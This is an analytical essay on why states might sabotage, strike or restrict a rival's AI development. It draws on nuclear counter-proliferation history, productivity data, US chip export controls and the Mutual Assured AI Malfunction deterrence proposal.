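
Foreign suppliers benefit from the American AI boom. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4%, according to the first official estimate (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). But much of the AI spending went on imported goods, so it added less to American output than the totals suggest (Econbrowser, 2026, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*). Two South Korean companies, Samsung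 and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's DRAM, a type of memory chip (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*).

South Korea and Taiwan would therefore lose heavily if someone stopped American AI development, but neither is likely to try. China is more plausible as a country that would try, and it benefits less from American AI. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, and the United States restricts sales of advanced chips there. If China would lose only 1 from the disruption, its C would be 5 and it would still gain from prevention. Policies that cut China off from American AI may slow its progress, but they also remove one of its reasons not to stop American AI development.

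The United States benefits from Chinese AI because American companies can download China's open-weight models for free. But it would lose little of this benefit in a strike, because the companies would keep the models they already had and lose only later ones.

A leading state could deliberately share its gains. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, calls this "reassure and reward" and gives joint AI development by American and Chinese firms as one example. In the baseline case, any benefit worth more than 2 would make a strike unattractive if the preventer would lose that benefit by attacking. Mueller notes that the rival may not trust the offer, because the leader could withdraw the benefit later. He also warns that sharing technology can make the rival better able to attack.

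### When growth becomes power

If AI makes the target's economy grow much faster than the preventer's, the preventer's loss L rises, because a larger economy can support more ships, missiles and research. If L is 15 instead of 10, the gain from prevention is 0.6 × 15 = 9, which is more than the cost of 7.

| Situation | L | Gain from prevention | C | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons program with no civilian value | 10 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
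| Preventer shares the benefits | 10 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Preventer shares the benefits, but the target grows faster | 15 | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| Target captures nearly all the benefits | 15 | 9 | 4 | +5 |

Civilian value discourages prevention when the two states share it, but encourages prevention when only one state captures it. L depends on the difference in growth between them. If AI raised output by a fifth in both countries, their relative power would hardly change, and both would have more to lose from a conflict.

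China's rise fits the table reasonably well. Its economy grew more than tenfold between 1990 and the early 2020s, which shifted power a great deal. Yet for most of that time American governments encouraged trade with China, and American companies made large profits from it. The US government became much more willing to restrict China's access to technology after more Americans came to see the relationship as one-sided. However, China's nuclear weapons and the gradual pace of its growth also discouraged more drastic action.

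The growth argument also depends on which part of AI development makes a country rich. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, is used across the economy and may take decades to spread. Ding thinks the country that spreads it most widely gains the most power, even if another country leads in the most advanced industries. In the 1980s, for example, Japan led much of the electronics industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But the United States put computers to use more widely, and Japan never caught up.

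If Ding is right, Americans may fear Chinese AI too much. He told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies, and ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports his view that China does much worse at this than people usually assume. A Chinese company could therefore train the world's best model without adding much to China's long-run power. By the same reasoning, Beijing should worry more about an American lead, since American businesses would make more use of it.

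Ding's theory also implies that a strike would be less useful. Suppose the extra 5 in L comes from companies adopting models that already exist. A strike on a frontier developer would delay the next model, but it wouldn't stop a bank from using the current one. Prevention would then avert 60% of the original 10 and none of the extra 5, so the gain would still be 6, less than the cost of 7. To slow adoption, the preventer would have to attack the data centres that run existing models for millions of customers, a much larger undertaking. It could also compete by helping its own companies use AI.

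However, Ding's theory is about economic power over decades. A government that fears a crippling cyberattack next year can't take much comfort from a rival's slow adoption of AI in factories and hospitals.

### How much has AI raised output?

Software is a good place to look for early effects of AI because programmers adopted it quickly and keep detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparisons with people who were also using AI without the researchers knowing.

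Demirer and colleagues found that AI coding tools, ranging from autocomplete to agents that complete whole tasks on their own, together increased commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. They also found that the number of new apps had risen across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

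They attribute this to AI speeding up some stages of the work while people still have to do others, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to replace the other. If both inputs matter equally, doubling the amount of code would raise final output by about 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%.

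That ceiling would disappear if AI could also do the human part of the work. The study covers several generations of tools up to early 2026, and each took over more of the process than the last. It leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, so it may miss some of the gains.

The effect on the whole economy is harder to see. American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), calculates that productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. He doubts that AI started the improvement, because AI investment was still small at the time. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a few industries account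 for most of the improvement and that AI adoption explains little of it.

Other studies have found similar results. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysed nearly 490,000 corporate earnings calls and found no measurable effect of AI on overall productivity, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards et al., 2026), a survey of American executives, found that many firms use AI but few use it deeply. The executives reported larger productivity gains than those measured. Most of AI's visible contribution to growth in 2026 has come from building data centres, with much less from using AI.

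Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, is more optimistic. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that he estimated American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025 and thought the economy was entering a "harvest phase" in which earlier investments pay off. The more recent figure of 2.1% doesn't support the view that growth is still accelerating, but one year of productivity data is weak evidence either way.

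Even if AI caused the whole improvement since 2022, the shift in power would be modest. Syverson calculates that growth of 2.2% instead of 1.5% would make output per person about 7% higher after a decade. If only the United States benefited, its economy would gain 7% on China's over that decade, which would be a weak reason for war. Some enthusiasts expect AI to raise productivity growth by 5 to 10 percentage points a year. An extra 5 points for five years would make the economy more than a quarter larger, and a rival that expected this would have a much larger L.

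A preventer can't rule this out from the current figures. Companies have to retrain workers and reorganise before they can make good use of a new technology, and official statistics count most of this effort as a cost rather than an investment. Measured productivity can therefore look weak for years and then rise quickly, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Syverson and his coauthors found that the weak period can last more than a decade for some technologies. Evidence from 2026 gives little support to an L of 15 today, but a government with a ten-year horizon will care more about forecasts than about last year's output.

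### Is AI too general for the nuclear comparison?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI is too different from nuclear technology for policy to follow the same model. They point out that AI has uses in every sector, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and that AI has no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. They also argue that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They recommend international standards like those that govern aviation and telecommunications.

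Their argument is a fairly strong case against copying the nuclear inspection system, and Vaynman and Volpe reach a similar conclusion. The argument is a weaker reason to expect less preventive action. If states can't agree on controls they can verify, a frightened government has fewer peaceful alternatives to sabotage or force. AI's generality also gives states more to lose by stopping a rival's program, but it could add more to the rival's strength if the program continues.

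The point about inputs has a similar limit. Horowitz and Kahn say that chip controls can't keep a technology from competitors for good, but they accept that the controls can give the leading country some time. In the baseline case, the preventer acted to gain a six-year delay and didn't need to stop the program forever. A shorter delay could also be enough if the preventer gave up little to get it and had a good use for the time.

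Horowitz and Kahn cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's enrichment sites to show how much a first nuclear weapon matters, but Iran had no nuclear weapon. The program that Israel and the United States attacked was still gaining capability gradually, and Iran described it as civilian. Neither fact protected it. Horowitz and Kahn also acknowledge that superintelligence, if built, might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage. A government that expects this could treat a rival's commercial AI industry much as Israel treated Iran's centrifuges.

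## Strikes, sabotage and export controls against a nuclear-armed rival

Israel could bomb Iran's centrifuges partly because Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in return. The United States and China, the main rivals in frontier AI, can each destroy the other's largest cities. None of the four differences between AI and nuclear programs covers this risk of nuclear retaliation, but it may matter more than any of them because it adds a possible catastrophe to C, the cost of prevention.

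Suppose the preventer would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, a hundred times the baseline loss L. The baseline strike gains it 6 and loses it 4, for a net gain of 2. A 0.2% chance of nuclear retaliation would cancel that gain, so the preventer would have to be at least 99.8% sure that its rival wouldn't retaliate that way. The table shows how this threshold changes if the preventer fears a larger loss.

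| Loss if the target succeeds (L) | Gain from a strike | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 60 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 59.6% |

In the bottom row, the preventer thinks losing the AI race would be as bad as a nuclear war. Whether a nuclear power would attack a rival's AI program therefore depends heavily on how bad its leaders think losing that race would be.

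### Which nuclear programs other states attacked

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected and statistically analyzed the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. A state was more likely to do either if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and concern about international condemnation made no apparent difference.

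In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data, and their estimate for past violent conflict matched the published one. This confirms the calculation, but because the rerun used the same cases, it doesn't test whether they were well chosen.

Every target in the data lacked nuclear weapons, so attackers had only conventional retaliation to fear. The finding about retaliation may therefore not apply to an AI program in a nuclear-armed state. The data also include plans that leaders considered and then dropped, often partly because they feared the consequences. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann describes how Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. Fear of international condemnation was one reason. The United States considered bombing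 North Korean facilities in 1994 but held back partly because it expected heavy military losses.

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941, starting with a failed British commando raid on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway. Most took place during existing wars. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. They left out American missile strikes on Iraqi facilities in 1993 and 1998.

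### How much time the strikes bought

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a 1981 raid. France had supplied the reactor for civilian use, and international inspectors monitored it. France refused to help the Iraqi program afterwards, but Saddam Hussein then put far more money and people into a secret enrichment program, which American analysts underestimated until the Gulf War. Some historians therefore think the raid made an Iraqi bomb more likely.

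Israel's strike on Syria was a clearer success. It destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help, before the reactor began operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins and did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another.

Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their nuclear work at one site and relied on foreign suppliers. Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted in 2012 that an attack on Iran would work less well because Iran had several sites, might have secret ones and could rebuild without much help. They also thought an attack was less likely than the media suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The two countries then exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024.

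In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for 12 days, and the United States joined in with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the program, while early intelligence assessments suggested a delay of only months (Davenport, 2025, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*). Sources told Reuters that before the campaign US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and that afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year (Reuters, via Arab News, 2026, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*).

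The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but added a delay of only about six months. With that delay instead of the baseline six years, s would be 0.05 and the gain would fall from 6 to 0.5.

This estimate probably understates what the strikes achieved. It measures how quickly Iran could build one bomb after deciding to, and Iran may not have decided. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* points out that rebuilding the whole program is a separate matter. The time to a first bomb stayed short largely because Iran seems to have kept its enriched uranium. International inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

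The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Preventing an Iranian bomb was a stated aim, but American forces concentrated on conventional targets. In May, US intelligence still estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a bomb.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, was more positive, concluding that the strikes had badly disrupted Iran's work on building an actual weapon, partly by killing key personnel, according to *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026). David Albright, the institute's head, told Reuters that bombing can destroy know-how, though not knowledge. He may be right, but outsiders can't easily measure lost expertise, and the official estimate did not change.

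Iran did serious harm to its attackers without a nuclear weapon by choking off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which blocked about a fifth of world oil supplies and set off an energy crisis. A truce in April led to a memorandum in June. It called for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium, at a minimum, while the United States waived sanctions (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). By early December talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

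The bombing also made the program harder to monitor. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The bombing began the next day, when inspectors had planned to visit. In November 2026 the inspectors still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has hurried to test weapons that might penetrate deeper than the bombs it used in 2025.

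In Debs and Monteiro's game-theoretic model, a state that can't see its rival's program may attack on suspicion alone. A strike that ends inspections can therefore make another strike more likely. The same could happen with AI, since a company whose data centres were attacked would probably stop publishing their location and capacity.

### Why the United States spared the Soviet and Chinese programs

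The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet program. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez that American leaders didn't think the public would accept an attack. He said they also did not want to trigger another war or look like the aggressor. The United States also had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army might have responded to an attack by overrunning Western Europe.

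Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union after its first nuclear test, before its arsenal could grow. In 1950 the Truman administration disowned its navy secretary, Francis Matthews, for publicly suggesting a war to compel peace. The Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he said he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites within a week. Eisenhower privately wondered whether he had a duty to start a war before the Soviet Union grew stronger, but his administration formally rejected preventive war in 1954.

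China's program was a much easier target in the early 1960s because China had no bomb. Kennedy's options included Taiwanese saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons, according to Fuhrmann. But under Lyndon Johnson, a State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political and military risks of an attack. In September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested its first bomb the following month.

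The State Department study came close to comparing s × L with C. It predicted a fairly small L, and an attack on the known sites might only have delayed the program. The prediction about L was fairly accurate. Kennedy had expected something much worse, but China kept a small arsenal for decades and the United States improved relations with it in the 1970s. A danger that seems to justify prevention may therefore look much smaller once officials study it, although the same study could have been wrong about a more aggressive rival.

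These cases also show that a great power can deter an attack before it has a nuclear weapon. China now has both a large conventional force and a nuclear arsenal. Without them, it would be a likely target for the United States by Fuhrmann and Kreps's criteria, since it is autocratic, has interests that conflict with American ones and fought American troops in the Korean War.

A nuclear arsenal doesn't completely protect a country from attack. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War, though they missed, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, when China already had the bomb.

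### Fearon's case that an AI lead would be less dangerous than it looks

James Fearon developed a model that explains preventive war, but in the collection by Kreps and colleagues he doubts that AGI gives a nuclear power enough reason to start one. He uses "AGI" to cover everything from current models to superintelligence.

His first premise is that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive a war with a determined major power. Now the United States can't safely invade North Korea, which has kept its weapons despite American wealth and military superiority.

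The second premise is that AGI is unlikely to change this. To change it, a state with AGI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Fearon argues that the attacker couldn't reliably estimate its chance of success because the operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it against the real target.

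Even a very accurate attack might not disarm a rival. If the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one survives. In the interview with Rodriguez, Winter-Levy said that a single submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

A perfect defence would be at least as hard to build. A rival could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear weapons into the defender's country in advance. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because of concerns about American missile defences. Cyberattacks on a rival's command systems might disable its forces for a time, but Fearon thinks states can protect these systems by isolating them from outside networks. The attacker would also have to bomb the rival or overthrow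 its government before the systems recovered.

Fearon concludes from these premises that a state with a large lead in AGI could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give up its most important interests. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. If so, falling behind in AI is less dangerous than many people fear, L is fairly small, and a preventive attack makes little sense.

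He also objects to discussions that assume AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, he says, the rational policy would be to destroy all AI work everywhere, by force if necessary. Even winning the race wouldn't make sense, because nobody could trust their own government with such powers. He accepts, however, that highly effective mind control would defeat his argument.

Fearon makes a good case that nuclear powers would survive a rival's lead in AI, but they could still suffer serious losses. He accepts that AGI could help a state take or hold territory that its nuclear rival doesn't consider vital. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Much of the military rivalry between the United States and China concerns interests of this kind.

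His argument therefore makes an L of 1,000 implausible but is compatible with an L of 10. In the earlier table, a preventer that expects a loss of 10 won't accept even a 1% chance of nuclear retaliation, though it may still find smaller measures worthwhile.

### Leaders who fear for their deterrent

Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its capabilities. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. Such a state would see itself in the bottom row of the table, where even a large risk of nuclear war looks acceptable.

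However, a frightened government has safer options than attacking. It can build more missiles, hide them better or keep more submarines at sea. China roughly doubled its stockpile between 2020 and 2025, to about 600 warheads. Fearon warns that such an arms race would be expensive and bring its own dangers, but it would let a state protect its deterrent without starting a war.

These measures work only if the state has time to carry them out. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI gives one side a military advantage faster than the other can adapt. A rival would probably notice a new network of sensors across the ocean, but it might not notice that its opponent had become much better at analysing existing satellite images. A government could therefore miss a real threat to its deterrent or react to one that doesn't exist.

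The most likely reason for a nuclear power to attack another's AI program is probably fear of losing its own deterrent. But its leaders would have to believe that the threat was imminent, that more missiles wouldn't help, and that an attack would stop the threat. They would also have to believe that their rival, whose nuclear weapons would still work, would not use them. Some leaders might convince themselves of all this in a severe crisis, but this is much less likely in peacetime.

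### How limited action can prevent a war

A nuclear power is more likely to slow its rival through hassling, which is limited, repeated action that the rival's gradual growth encourages. Many officials and academics worry that such operations could escalate into war. *Hassling* (Schram 2021) shows that they can also prevent war by weakening a rising state enough to make a peaceful bargain possible.

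In Powell's example, war was certain if a state was about to gain more than 20 percentage points in its chance of winning. Suppose a rising state is about to gain 30 points, and its rival can remove 12 of them through hassling. The remaining gain of 18 points is below the limit. If the hassling destroys 3% of the stake, the two states lose much less than the 20% that a war would destroy. The rising state also keeps most of its gain.

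Schram applies the model to Israel's 2007 strike on Syria, American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. No larger war followed the strike on Syria. The other two cases ended in full invasions, in 2003 and 2022, so they are better evidence that hassling can postpone a war than that it can prevent one.

Being good at hassling can make things worse. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, considers a rising state that doesn't know how far it can go before its rival responds with hassling or war. If the rival becomes visibly better at limited strikes, the rising state may expect a strike instead of a war and take more risks. For example, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days in 1998 after Iraq had turned away inspectors. Schram suggests that this led Saddam to expect only more limited bombing if he kept obstructing inspectors,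 and that this expectation helped lead to the 2003 invasion. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on what Saddam was thinking, which is hard to establish.

Improved capabilities can also make a state too predictable. A government that would not go to war may still deter a rival that isn't sure of this. Once the rival knows that it faces only sabotage, it can accept the damage and calculate how much to invest.

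Limited pressure can also provoke the war it was meant to avoid. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil in response to Japanese expansion in Asia. Japan had enough oil for perhaps two years, so its leaders thought they had to fight soon or not at all, and they attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

AI offers many openings for hassling because there is nearly always another training run or shipment of chips to interfere with. If each operation delayed the target by two months and the preventer managed two a year, the target would make only eight months of progress each year. It would gain about 9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of 14, and after three years it would be a year behind where it would otherwise have been.

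A delay that would matter little in a ten-year nuclear program could change who leads in AI, because the best American and Chinese models are only months apart. But the state causing the delays may not be able to keep causing them. Schram points out that a target can fix a software weakness after detecting an attack, so the attacker may be able to use it only once. Developers would also improve their security, and some could move their work to another site.

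### Sabotage and the problem of attribution

Sabotage can include cyberattacks, damage by insiders and interference with equipment or supplies. The best-known sabotage of a nuclear program is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. The United States and Israel were probably responsible, but neither has officially admitted it. Iran replaced the broken machines and later expanded its enrichment program.

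Secrecy lowers C because the target may not know whom to punish. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation work poorly against attacks the attacker can conceal or deny. This is one reason AI developers can't rely on their government's nuclear weapons to protect them from sabotage.

However, a secret attacker gives up some influence over the target. A state that hides its role can't offer to stop the attacks in return for a slower AI program, or build a reputation for punishing certain kinds of research. Proposals to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), therefore work only if the target has a fairly good idea of who would attack and why.

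An AI developer may not know that it has been attacked, because large training runs also fail through faulty chips and ordinary software errors. Suppose a developer has 50 serious failures, one of them caused by sabotage. If investigators recognise sabotage 90% of the time but also mistake 10% of ordinary failures for it, they will report about six cases of sabotage, about five of which will be accidents. In a crisis, a government could easily retaliate against a rival for an accident.

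Fearon sees a possible benefit in the same uncertainty. Armed forces that can't tell whether an enemy has broken into their systems will be less confident that a complicated operation would work. If both sides have this problem, both could be slightly less willing to start a war.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

At least one state has openly attacked commercial data centres. In early March 2026, shortly after the war between Iran and the US-Israeli coalition began, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a facility in Bahrain. At the time, Iran was attacking many kinds of targets in Gulf countries that host American forces.

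There is no good evidence that Iran was trying to stop AI development. Iranian media said the data centres supported American military and intelligence operations. The facilities provided cloud services to customers in the region, and damaging them would have done little to delay the next frontier model. Iran also had no leading AI developer that could have benefited from a delay.

The attacks show that data centres are vulnerable to fairly cheap weapons. They are weaker evidence of how many data centres a state would need to destroy to stop a rival, because cloud companies can move much of their customers' work to other regions. The attacks also took place during an ongoing war, in countries without nuclear weapons. Attacking a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be far more dangerous, because the United States and China are nuclear powers.

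### Export controls on AI chips

American export controls are the main example of a state trying to slow a rival's AI development. The government has changed them repeatedly since 2022, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that stayed within the limits.

| Date | US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them |
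| October 2023 | Extends the limits to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and adds about 140 organisations to a trade blacklist |
| January–May 2025 | Biden issues a rule limiting chip sales to most countries, and the Trump administration withdraws it |
| April–August 2025 | Stops sales of another Nvidia chip, the H20, then agrees to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue |
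| December 2025–January 2026 | Agrees to allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25%, with case-by-case licensing |

The Commerce Department justified the 2022 rules by pointing to China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction and its human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a broader aim that September, saying the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, described a different approach of selling China weaker chips to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

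The controls have probably greatly reduced China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of the Chinese total, which implies that China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million. Nobody knows how many China would have bought without the controls, but its largest technology companies had the money to buy many more. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

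The effect on the best Chinese models is harder to see, since their lag behind American ones has not clearly grown. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800 chips, which the first version of the export controls had allowed. Chinese developers may also have made up for a lack of chips by learning from American models.

The export controls may still have worked. Without them, Chinese companies might have caught up or taken the lead, but we can't observe what would have happened. A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run, and test scores don't directly measure either. If military power depends on running millions of copies of a model, a state whose models are a few months behind in quality could be much further behind in practice.

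China has responded by supporting its own chip industry. In 2024 the government set up a third national semiconductor fund of about $48 billion, and Huawei has become the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad. When the United States relaxed its export rules in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some of the chips it offered. Beijing evidently cares about becoming independent of American suppliers, since a government that only wanted the best hardware quickly would have encouraged companies to buy.

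China has also retaliated with export controls. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, and in April 2025 it restricted several rare earths. In October 2025 it announced much broader controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for products from cars to fighter jets. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to many more Chinese companies.

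If retaliation raised C from 1 to 3, the export control in the earlier example would no longer be worthwhile, because its benefit was only 2. The control could also become less effective over time if it encouraged China to build a chip industry that didn't need foreign suppliers. If China gets fewer chips from Taiwan, it also has less to lose from a war that would destroy Taiwan's factories.

### Are the controls prevention or economic competition?

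A country that only wanted to make money from AI chips would sell as many as it could. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion when the government blocked sales of its H20 chip. American companies were willing to sell, which suggests the government had another reason for refusing to let them, and Sullivan's remark about keeping a large lead fits prevention well. The 2022 and 2023 controls were therefore a clear case of preventive action.

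Commercial motives could still explain part of the policy. Controls on chips help American AI companies compete with Chinese ones, even though they hurt American chipmakers. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment may also protect manufacturers in the United States and allied countries from future Chinese competition.

US export controls became much harder to describe as prevention after the summer of 2025. A government that takes a share of the revenue from chip sales has a financial interest in selling more, and Washington and Beijing were bargaining over technology restrictions alongside rare earths and tariffs. Lutnick's idea of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips could be a subtler form of prevention, because a dependent rival is easier to cut off later. But it only works if China keeps buying those chips, and Chinese officials were already telling companies to buy domestic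 ones.

The changes also suggest that American leaders did not expect Chinese AI to threaten their nuclear deterrent within a few years. If they had, they probably would not have let China buy better chips in exchange for a quarter of the revenue, unless they thought those chips would make little difference.

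## Forecasts of preventive action against AI programs

American leaders may not expect a sudden shift in power, but some analysts do. *Demonstrating Restraint* puts two forecasts of preventive action at opposite extremes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage a rival that gets close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think a war over AI is unlikely. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how fast AI will improve and how far ahead the leader will be.

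### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals could respond, and might even neutralise their nuclear forces. Its rivals would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they think the state can control it.

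Under what Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, which gives it a reason not to try. Rivals could start with espionage and covert interference in training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and eventually bomb data centres. This resembles Debs and Monteiro's result that a credible threat can deter investment without a war when the program is visible.

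The argument depends on sabotage being fairly easy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that it is, because large data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most developers have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. In terms of the simple model, L is enormous, s is high and C is fairly low.

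For MAIM to work, rivals must notice a dangerous project in time and be able to damage it faster than its owner can repair or move it. The owner must believe that they would attack, and the attack must not start a larger war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They also recommend inspections, remote sites for data centres, and restraint in protecting AI projects against sabotage. That restraint would require a government to deliberately leave one of its most valuable industries partly exposed.

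The main proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Ordinary commercial development could continue, which makes deterrence easier because the target can keep its civilian income by staying below the line. In the earlier example, a 24% risk of a strike was enough to make a target give up the dangerous part of its program, while giving up the whole program took a 67% risk.

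To act preventively, outsiders would have to recognise recursive self-improvement when it began. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. If AI gradually takes over the rest of the research, a foreign intelligence service would have to detect the last stage of a change inside a company that had looked much the same for years.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

In an early response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that a state loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well carry on. In the simple model, this means h, the extra harm from being struck, is zero. A target with a civilian return of 20 then invests unless the risk of a strike exceeds 28/30, or 93%.

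Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that continues its AI project, because protecting the project takes money and effort away from research. If protection raised the investment cost k from 2 to 8, the threshold would fall from 93% to 73%. But protection would also make the sabotage less likely to succeed, and the target might be better off on balance.

AI companies have good commercial reasons to protect their models from thieves, so better security is weak evidence about what their government wants. This casts doubt on the view of some forecasters that a state would confirm its hostile intentions by hardening its facilities despite repeated warnings.

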